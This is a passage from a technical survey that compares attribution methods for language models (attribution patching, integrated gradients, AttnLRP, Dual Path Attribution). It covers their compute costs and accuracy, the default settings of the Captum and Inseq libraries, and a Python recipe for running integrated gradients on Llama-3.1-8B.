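Even so, Syed and colleagues found circuits, the small sets of connections responsible for a task, better than the existing automated methods did. Deciding which connections belong to a circuit requires a rough ranking, which is easier than estimating each effect. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then measuring the selected components exactly. A filter does the most harm when it misses important components. They identify two common causes of such misses and change the method to reduce them.

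### Few-step integrated gradients for circuits

Using IG instead of a single gradient reduces these errors, but the compute required depends on which values are interpolated. The most common variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), interpolates the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in a few steps. At each step, one backward pass gives the gradients at all components. EAP-IG then multiplies each component's average gradient by that component's change between the prompts.

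Other variants move internal activations directly, either for a whole layer or for one head at a time. These are the passes for one pair of prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 steps:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| IG, moving the input embeddings | 12 | 10 |
| IG, one layer at a time | about 320 | 320 |
| Activation patching, one head at a time | about 1,030 | 0 |
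| IG, one head at a time | about 10,240 | 10,240 |

Applying IG to one attention head at a time takes about 20 times as much computation as measuring each head's effect exactly, which requires only one forward pass with that head's activations replaced. By completeness, the IG scores for a head's activations sum to that same effect, so the extra computation is worthwhile only for dividing the effect among them. Interpolating all of a layer's activations together preserves completeness for the layer as a whole. EAP-IG does not preserve completeness, because it interpolates the embeddings in a straight line while the internal activations follow curved paths.

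In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error in these approximations and tested a second-order correction, which adds the term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ for a change $\delta$ in the activation. Their multi-step version divides the change into equal parts and applies the correction in each. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

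| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG, 10 steps | Second-order, 5 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, factual | 41.6 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | not run | 3.5 |

Ten gradients removed about four fifths of the error on the first two rows but only about a fifth on the factual tasks. The smaller reduction is odd because IG for a single head should converge to the measured effect. Two approximations also had nearly the same error, which suggests that both had almost converged. If so, the patching measurement and the gradients probably did not correspond to exactly the same intervention, and more steps would not remove the remaining error.

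A second-order correction at only one point can increase the error, which is consistent with the slow convergence of the Taylor series for $1 - e^{-5x}$. On Pythia's IOI task, it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Dividing the change into $K$ steps and correcting each one reduces the error bound in proportion to $1/K^2$, but the midpoint rule has the same rate and needs no second derivatives. With compute equal to 10 backward passes, the midpoint rule's error bound is a sixteenth of the multi-step method's.

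Zhang and Wang call IG infeasible for models with 8 billion or more parameters, where they estimate 25 GPU-days per task. They report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the single-step correction. These figures are inconsistent, because by their count the correction takes two backward passes per head and IG takes 10, so IG would take six GPU-days or less. The correction also takes more passes per head than an exact measurement, which needs only one forward pass.

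### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Exact measurements of some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of attribution patching on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly and use the sample's median error to correct every unmeasured estimate. If the median sampled estimate is 0.02 too low, they add 0.02 to all the others. They use the rest of the budget for exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

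On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, with 256 measurements per layer, this approach lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. The tests also covered models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Errors also recur across prompts of the same task. After measuring a few prompts, Zhang and colleagues could correct each head's average effect on new prompts without further measurements, which reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion. They project that within a few thousand prompts, this correction would save as much computation as the initial measurements used.

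Nobody has published a similar correction for input tokens. It might be harder there because tokens, unlike heads, change from prompt to prompt.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit of the predicted token and passes it back through the network. Each neuron receives a share, called its relevance, and divides it among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a neuron's value of 6, and the neuron has a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 2 and 1. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to all parts of a transformer, including attention. According to the paper, this takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

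The original software replaced PyTorch's backward function in every layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proved that a modified gradient × input gives the same scores. The forward pass stays the same. Ordinary backpropagation already handles the linear layers correctly, so only activation functions, products and normalization need new rules.

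*How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, from the documentation of LXT, a library for AttnLRP, derives the rule for SiLU. The backward pass uses the ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)/z$ instead of the slope at the current input $z$. At $z = 2$, the slope is 1.09, so gradient × input would assign 2.18. The ratio is 0.88, so the rule assigns 1.76, which exactly matches the output.

This ratio is also the average slope of SiLU between 0 and $z$, so the rule computes IG exactly for this one function with a baseline of zero, without extra computation. The rule for products has the same property, since AttnLRP and IG with a zero baseline both give each factor of $z_a z_b$ half of the relevance. Arras and colleagues implement this by writing the product as the sum of two equal halves and blocking the gradient through one of them, which leaves the value unchanged and halves the gradient.

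Applying IG separately to each operation does not give IG for the whole network, because the intermediate values would not fall to zero in straight lines if the embeddings did. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can depend on how the software groups a calculation. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. IG on the whole product assigns 8 to each number under either grouping.

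AttnLRP makes normalization linear by treating each vector's divisor as a constant. For softmax, it uses ordinary gradient × input, which changes the total attribution. Suppose both attention scores are zero, so a head attends equally to two tokens with values of 4 and 2 and outputs 3. The product rule passes 1 and 0.5 to the two values and the remaining 1.5 to the attention weights. Gradient × input then multiplies the softmax gradient by scores of zero, so the 1.5 is lost. Arras and colleagues describe softmax as having a hidden bias, because it produces nonzero weights even from zero inputs.

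An older version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants. In the example, it gives the values 2 and 1, which add up to the full 3, but ignores how the tokens influenced the attention weights. A study by You and colleagues used BERT to compare both versions with the effect of removing one token at a time from film reviews. The version with fixed attention agreed better with these measurements, particularly when they fixed the weights in the middle and late layers.

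When LRP conserves relevance, its scores add up to the logit, which equals the total of the IG scores only if the logit at the baseline is zero. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP rules for transformers also leave out positional encoding, which can also make the totals wrong.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. The target was the difference between the two logits, and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

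| Method | BERT-large | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.641 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| LRP, fixed attention | 0.560 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.555 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.212 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

On the Llama models, changing the backward rules more than doubled the score of gradient × input. On GPT2-XL, however, LRP with fixed attention did better than AttnLRP, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference between model families.

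This test omits IG because IG requires extra computation and users have no reliable way to choose its baseline, so the results do not show how close AttnLRP comes to the full integral. The test also assumes that a model which chooses the right verb form did so because of the subject. The modified gradient ran 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and almost twice as fast on BERT.

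### Dual Path Attribution

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues developed a similar method for current language models, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which they first published as *Dual Path Attribution*. The method starts with the vector that the output layer uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backward through the layers. Each input token's score is the dot product of the resulting vector with the token's embedding.

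Dual Path Attribution is named for the two paths it follows through each layer. The feed-forward step multiplies a content vector by a gate that controls how much of it passes through. The method first holds the gate fixed and follows the content, then holds the content fixed and follows the gate, using the ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)/z$. In attention, the values are the content, and the queries and keys control where it goes. The method combines the two paths with adjustable weights.

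By default, content and control each get a weight of one half, and queries and keys share the control half equally. With these weights, the formulas give the same rules as AttnLRP, including the fixed normalization and the ordinary derivative for softmax. The paper's main comparison does not include AttnLRP, so its results are best read as evidence for this whole family of rules.

| Method | Held fixed | Replaced by a linear rule | Do the scores add up? |
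|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Nothing | The whole network, by its slope at the input | No |
| LRP, fixed attention | Attention weights, size used in normalization | Activation functions | To the logit, apart from biases |
| AttnLRP | Size used in normalization | Activation functions, products, softmax | No, softmax absorbs part |
| Dual Path Attribution | Size used in normalization; one path at a time | Activation functions, softmax | No, softmax absorbs part |

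Jantsch and colleagues measured the difference between the sum of the scores and the logit on 200 factual statements. It averaged 0.73 of the logit, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. A value close to 1 is expected if the gradient × input scores add up to almost zero, as the argument about normalization predicts. Jantsch and colleagues call the loss of about 2.3% per layer small, but over 32 layers it comes to 74%. Completeness therefore fails in practice, and the total cannot be used to check the scores.

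The faithfulness tests replaced the embeddings of selected tokens in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros. One measure keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and records how much of the correct word's probability remains. The other removes those tokens instead. The table gives the first measure minus the second, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better:

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
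|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Path Attribution | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

IG was clearly better than gradient × input here, whereas *Jacobian Scopes* and the test that timed Grad-ELLM found little or no advantage for IG. The additional gradients can therefore help, depending on the texts and how the test removes tokens. But Dual Path Attribution did even better with one backward pass. Average attention weights, which need no gradients, also beat IG on all three data sets.

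Jantsch and colleagues timed their method against activation patching rather than IG. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method took 5.0 seconds for the factual statements, compared with 14.9 for activation patching, and 129 seconds for the questions about longer texts, compared with 5,371. Its advantage grows with text length because the number of backward passes stays the same.

The method can also score internal components. On the IOI task, its scores for the 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from exact activation patching, and 14 heads were in the top 20 under both methods.

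Dual Path Attribution explains a logit instead of a log-probability, so it misses that a token can become more probable because its competitors' logits fall. Jantsch and colleagues explain the logit because the gradient through the final softmax vanishes when the model is very confident. Arras and colleagues explain the difference between two logits, which recovers part of the missing information when there is one obvious competitor.

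### Plain gradients, gradient × input and five-step IG on reasoning models

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison on long texts in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They wanted to find the shortest set of reasoning steps, each about a sentence long, from which a model still reaches the correct answer. They studied five open-weight models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters.

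The method first measures how strongly each step influences every later one. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the later step, computes the gradient of that sum with respect to the embeddings of the earlier step, and takes the gradient's length. One backward pass per later step gives the influence of all the steps before it. The method then tries deleting steps, starting with the least influential. It keeps a deletion only if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remains reasonably probable.

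Nikankin and colleagues repeated this with gradient × input and with five-step IG, using the average embedding of the reasoning text as the baseline. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, with two other ways of ordering the deletions for comparison:

| Order of deletion | Share of steps left |
|---|---|
| Five-step IG | 26.1% |
| Length of the gradient | 27.8% |
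| Gradient × input | 29.2% |
| Random | 30.0% |
| Judgment of another language model | 41.6% |

IG left the fewest steps, but its lead over the plain gradient was only 1.7 percentage points. The share of steps left varied by about 14 points from problem to problem, so with 121 problems each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Nikankin and colleagues found the gain too small to justify the much greater computation and used the plain gradient in the rest of their work.

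For this model, the analyzed part of the reasoning had about 43 steps per problem, so the plain gradient takes about 43 backward passes per problem and five-step IG takes about 215. Fifty-step IG would take more than 2,000.

However, the experiment is not very sensitive to the quality of the scores. The program checks every deletion by running the model, which corrects many mistakes in the ranking, and even a random order left only 30.0% of the steps. Five integration steps may also be too few for the integral to converge. The scores could therefore differ by more than a small gain in this test suggests.

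## What Captum, Inseq and similar toolkits compute

With open-source libraries, users can compute integrated gradients in a few lines of code. The libraries' default settings determine the number of passes, the baseline, the memory needed and the quantity that the scores explain. Captum is a general library for PyTorch models, and Inseq builds on it for text generation.

Captum's current version, 0.9.0, was released on April 17, 2026 (piwheels, *captum*). It requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later (Captum, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*).

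### Captum runs IG once per output token

Captum's class for explaining generated text with gradients is `LLMGradientAttribution`. It wraps another method, usually `LayerIntegratedGradients`, which computes IG at a chosen layer. For token scores, that layer is the embedding table. If the user supplies no answer, the model first generates up to 25 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step.

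The source code of Captum then goes through the answer token by token:

1. It appends the earlier output tokens to the prompt.
2. It runs IG on this text, with the log-probability of the current output token as the target. At each point on the line, the model computes vocabulary scores for every position, and the code keeps only those for the last one.
3. It removes the scores of the earlier output tokens and adds up the values within each prompt token's embedding. This gives one row of the attribution matrix.

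After the loop, the code adds the rows to get a single set of scores for the whole answer. It always computes the full matrix, even if the user wants only these scores. In the earlier example with a 100-token answer, that takes about 95 times as many operations as using a summed target.

The code appends the real output tokens to the baseline too, so their scores are zero and removing them does not affect completeness.

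Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives the number of forward and backward passes for IG as the step count times the number of examples. The language-model class repeats the IG calculation for every output token. `LayerIntegratedGradients` also makes two extra forward passes per token to record the embeddings of the input and the baseline. With the default of 50 steps, one output token takes 52 forward and 50 backward passes, and a 100-token answer takes 5,200 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

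Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes a faster option, `forward_in_tokens=False`, which computes the probabilities of all output tokens in one forward pass. Only `LLMAttribution`, the class for methods that change the prompt and observe the output, has this option. `LLMGradientAttribution` lacks it, so it needs separate forward passes for each output token.

The same class offers a substitute for IG that needs less computation. Its source code also accepts `LayerGradientXActivation`, although Captum's official tutorial, *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, describes `LayerIntegratedGradients` as the only supported gradient method. Applied to the embedding table, `LayerGradientXActivation` computes gradient × input with an all-zero baseline, and it needs one backward pass per output token instead of 50.

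### The default baseline is a token

According to Captum's documentation, IG uses zero as the baseline if the user provides none. For `LayerIntegratedGradients`, however, the input consists of token IDs, so Captum fills the baseline with ID 0 and passes it through the embedding table. The integration path therefore starts at the embedding of whichever token has that ID.

Token ID 0 is the unknown-token marker in Llama 2 and an exclamation mark in Llama 3. The default scores for a Llama 3 prompt therefore account for the difference in the answer's probability between the real prompt and a row of exclamation marks. This baseline is legitimate, but few users would choose it deliberately, and its scores are not comparable with those from all-zero embeddings.

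The user can supply another token's ID through the `baselines` argument. No token ID corresponds to an all-zero embedding, so the simplest way to use that baseline is to compute the input embeddings first and apply the ordinary `IntegratedGradients` class to them, as the recipe below does.

### Fifty points in one batch

Captum has three default settings that matter for computation:

| Argument | Default | Effect |
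|---|---|---|
| `n_steps` | 50 | 50 gradients per target |
| `method` | `"gausslegendre"` | Gauss–Legendre quadrature |
| `internal_batch_size` | `None` | All points in one batch |

The last default causes the most trouble on large models. In the earlier example of Llama-3.1-8B and a text of 1,099 tokens, it leads to about 216 GB of activation memory, or nearly 300 GB if the user has not frozen the weights. Captum does not freeze them automatically, but it requests gradients only for the embeddings, so it avoids storing weight gradients.

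The vocabulary scores for all positions of the 50 copies take another 14 GB in a 16-bit format.

Setting `internal_batch_size=4` reduces the activation memory to about 17 GB without changing the step count. `LLMGradientAttribution` passes this argument to IG, so the call can be `llm_attr.attribute(inp, target=answer, internal_batch_size=4)`.

Captum's *FAQ* suggests using either this setting or fewer steps when memory runs out. Smaller chunks are the better first choice, since fewer steps make the approximation less accurate. The FAQ also recommends the largest chunks that fit in memory, because running more chunks in sequence takes longer. This is good advice for short prompts, but larger chunks save little time on long texts.

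Even short texts can need a lot of memory with the default. Captum's tutorial loads the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in four bits and does not set a chunk size. Its prompt has 18 tokens and its sample answer has 15. At the last answer token, 50 copies of the text need about 9.5 GB of activation memory, more than the four-bit weights.

Captum computes the points on the line in the model's own number format, so for a 16-bit model they are rounded to 16 bits, but it weights and adds the gradients in 32 bits.

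### Missing checks and trapezoidal weights

With `return_convergence_delta=True`, Captum's IG classes return a pair containing the scores and the completeness gap. The language-model class calls `.detach()` directly on this pair, which raises an error because a pair, unlike a tensor, has no such method. The published source code still contains a `skip_tokens` argument that the current reference has dropped, so the error may no longer occur in version 0.9.0. A test on a two-token answer would show whether it does.

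Users can also compute the gap for every row themselves with two forward passes, one over the real prompt and the answer, and one over the baseline prompt and the same answer.

If the gap is large, Captum's documentation recommends a larger `n_steps`, although a small gap does not guarantee accurate scores.

The trapezoidal rule can produce a gap of its own because its weights do not add up to 1 in Seldon's copy of Captum's code. tdhook, another interpretability library, adapted the same Captum file and has the same weights, so the error very probably comes from Captum's original. With 17 points, the error makes the scores 5.9% too small, which misses a 5% tolerance even if the gradient is constant.

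Multiplying all scores by $n/(n-1)$ corrects the error exactly. The gap the software returns is still based on the uncorrected scores, so the user has to recompute it. Gauss–Legendre quadrature and the midpoint rule (`riemann_middle`) do not need this correction.

### Inseq

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) introduced Inseq, a toolkit for explaining models that generate sequences. It loads models from Hugging Face, the main platform for open-weight models, and computes attributions at every generation step. The latest release listed by Gitpedia, which mirrors the project's description, is version 0.7.0 from February 2, 2026.

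Inseq computes IG with Captum's `IntegratedGradients` class, as Inseq's *gradient attribution* shows, so it defaults to the same 50 steps, Gauss–Legendre rule and single large batch. Its scores still differ from those of Captum's language-model class in three ways.

With decoder-only models, Inseq attributes each output token to all the text before it, including earlier output tokens, while Captum attributes it only to the prompt. Inseq's rows of scores can therefore serve as input for methods such as CAGE. Inseq also moves the earlier output tokens from the baseline to their real embeddings along with the prompt, whereas Captum keeps them fixed, so the two libraries integrate along different paths and give different prompt scores.

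By default, Inseq also attributes the probability of each output token, not its log-probability. Adding up the rows gives scores for the sum of the token probabilities, which is neither the probability of the whole answer nor its logarithm. Users can select another target with the `attributed_fn` argument and can register their own functions for it.

One of Inseq's built-in targets is the difference in probability between two possible outputs. Its guide uses this target to examine why an English–Italian model translates "I said hi to the manager" as "Ho salutato il manager", with the masculine article, instead of "la manager". According to the guide, such comparisons become difficult when the alternatives have different numbers of tokens.

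The third difference is how Inseq turns the values within an embedding into one score. By default, it takes the length of the vector and then scales the scores for each output token so that they sum to 1. Suppose that two tokens have embeddings of only two numbers each, with these IG values:

| Token | IG values | Captum's score | Vector length | Inseq's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3 | 0 | 4.24 | 0.81 |
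| B | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |

Captum attributes the whole change to B, while Inseq ranks A far above B. Inseq's scores also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the probability. They sum to 1 by construction, so their total cannot be used to check the attribution. The output object still contains the unaggregated IG values, and summing these within each embedding restores the signs and completeness.

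Storing these values at 32 bits each takes 1.8 GB for 1,099 tokens of text, 100 output tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A 1,000-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes about 33 GB. Captum sums each row immediately and keeps only one number per token. Inseq's *v0.6.0* reduces GPU memory use by moving tensors to the computer's main memory earlier.

Inseq runs IG separately for each output token, as Captum does. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq* describes a shortcut that takes all the scores from the last generation step, but it applies only to two attention-based methods. To explain only part of an answer, a user can set `attr_pos_start` and `attr_pos_end`. Explaining 10 of 100 output tokens this way takes roughly a tenth of the computation.

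The project's examples use more steps than the default. One sets `n_steps=100`, and another sets `n_steps=500` with `internal_batch_size=50`. For the 8-billion-parameter model with the 1,099-token text, 500 steps would take more than three hours, about 10 times the 19 minutes estimated earlier for 50 steps. An `internal_batch_size` of 50 is also too large for this case, because processing 50 points at once needs as much memory as Captum's default run.

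Inseq supports models spread over several GPUs. It can also load quantized models because it passes loading options to Hugging Face's Transformers library. Long texts still need small chunks, even with a quantized model.

### Alibi and Interpreto

Alibi is an explanation library from Seldon. Its IG class takes TensorFlow or Keras models, so it is of little use for the many open-weight language models that run only in PyTorch. It offers the same five quadrature rules as Captum. The example for Alibi 0.9.5 uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 steps and an internal batch size of 100.

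This batch size limits memory only when the program explains several inputs together or uses more than 100 steps. With one text and 50 steps, all the points fit into one batch. Alibi makes a summed target easy to specify, because its `target_fn` argument accepts any function that reduces the model's predictions to a single number.

Interpreto, a newer library for Hugging Face models, offers IG for text classifiers and generators. Its scores match Captum's only if both use the same target, baseline, quadrature rule and step count, so anyone comparing the two should set these explicitly.

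| | Captum's language-model class | Inseq, decoder-only models | Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch | TensorFlow, Keras |
| Default target | Log-probability of each output token | Probability of each output token | Set by the user |
| Tokens with scores | Prompt | Prompt and earlier output | Input |
| Rule and steps | Gauss–Legendre, 50 | Gauss–Legendre, 50 | Gauss–Legendre, 50 |
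| Points per batch | All | All | Up to 100 |

### A recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model

A summed target requires a custom forward function in Captum. The FAQ's general method is to wrap the model in a function that adds up the chosen outputs. The code below does this for Llama-3.1-8B. It assumes that `model` is already on the GPU in bfloat16 and that `prompt_ids` and `answer_ids` are one-row tensors of the prompt and answer token IDs.

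```python
import torch
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients

# 1. Freeze the weights and look up the embeddings.
model.eval().requires_grad_(False)
P, T = prompt_ids.shape[1], answer_ids.shape[1]
embed = model.get_input_embeddings()
x, answer = embed(prompt_ids).float(), embed(answer_ids).float()
base = torch.zeros_like(x)

# 2. Choose the target.
chosen = [0]                  # the first answer token
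# chosen = list(range(T))     # summed target: the whole answer

def target(points):
    text = torch.cat([points, answer.expand(len(points), -1, -1)], dim=1)
    text = text[:, :P + max(chosen)].to(model.dtype)
    hidden = model.model(inputs_embeds=text, use_cache=False).last_hidden_state
    logits = model.lm_head(hidden[:, [P - 1 + t for t in chosen]]).float()
    ids = answer_ids[:, chosen].expand(len(points), -1).unsqueeze(2)
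    return logits.log_softmax(-1).gather(2, ids).sum(dim=(1, 2))

# 3. Set the tolerance for the completeness gap.
with torch.no_grad():
    rise = (target(x) - target(base)).item()
limit = max(0.05, 0.05 * abs(rise))

# 4. Run IG in chunks of four points, check, and raise the step count.
ig, old = IntegratedGradients(target), None
for m in (50, 100, 200, 400):
    values, gap = ig.attribute(x, baselines=base, n_steps=m,
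                               internal_batch_size=4,
                               return_convergence_delta=True)
    scores = values.sum(-1)[0]          # one score per prompt token
    if (old is not None and abs(gap.item()) < limit
            and (scores - old).norm() < 0.1 * old.norm()):
        break
    old = scores
else:
    print("The scores have not converged.")
```

The function `target` receives several points on the line at once and returns one number for each. It appends the answer's real embeddings to the prompt, runs the model and reads the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens. Switching from one token to the summed target changes a single line of code. The model computes vocabulary scores only at the positions that predict a chosen token, and it skips the text after the last of them.

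The loop uses the same limits as the stopping procedure described earlier but requires only one successful comparison. It needs at least two rounds, or 150 gradients. For the example with a 1,000-token prompt and 100-token answer, these take about 36 seconds on an A100 at the speed assumed earlier. All four rounds take 750 gradients, or about three minutes, and a real program may be several times slower. Captum does not reuse gradients from earlier rounds, so the trapezoidal rule would not save any here.

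Processing four points at a time takes about 17 GB on top of the 16 GB of weights, so the run fits on a 48 GB card. On a 24 GB card, the chunk size has to be 1, and even that leaves little free memory.

The all-zero baseline also erases the markers that separate the user's message from the rest of the prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues kept such markers in their translation example. Copying `x` into `base` and setting only the message's embeddings to zero keeps them here, and the scores then reflect only the effect of the message.

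To get one row per sentence, the user can set `chosen` to the positions of one sentence at a time. Five 20-token sentences take five runs, which at 50 steps total about $8.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or roughly a minute. Sharing the forward passes would save about 40% of this work, but `IntegratedGradients` accepts only one target per run.

A full matrix takes one run per answer token. Captum's language-model class can also compute the matrix, but the loop above returns a gap for each row and lets each row stop at its own step count. The loop also takes the answer as token IDs. If the user passes text to Captum's class instead, the tokenizer may add a start marker, and the class then computes 50 gradients to attribute it as though the model had generated it.
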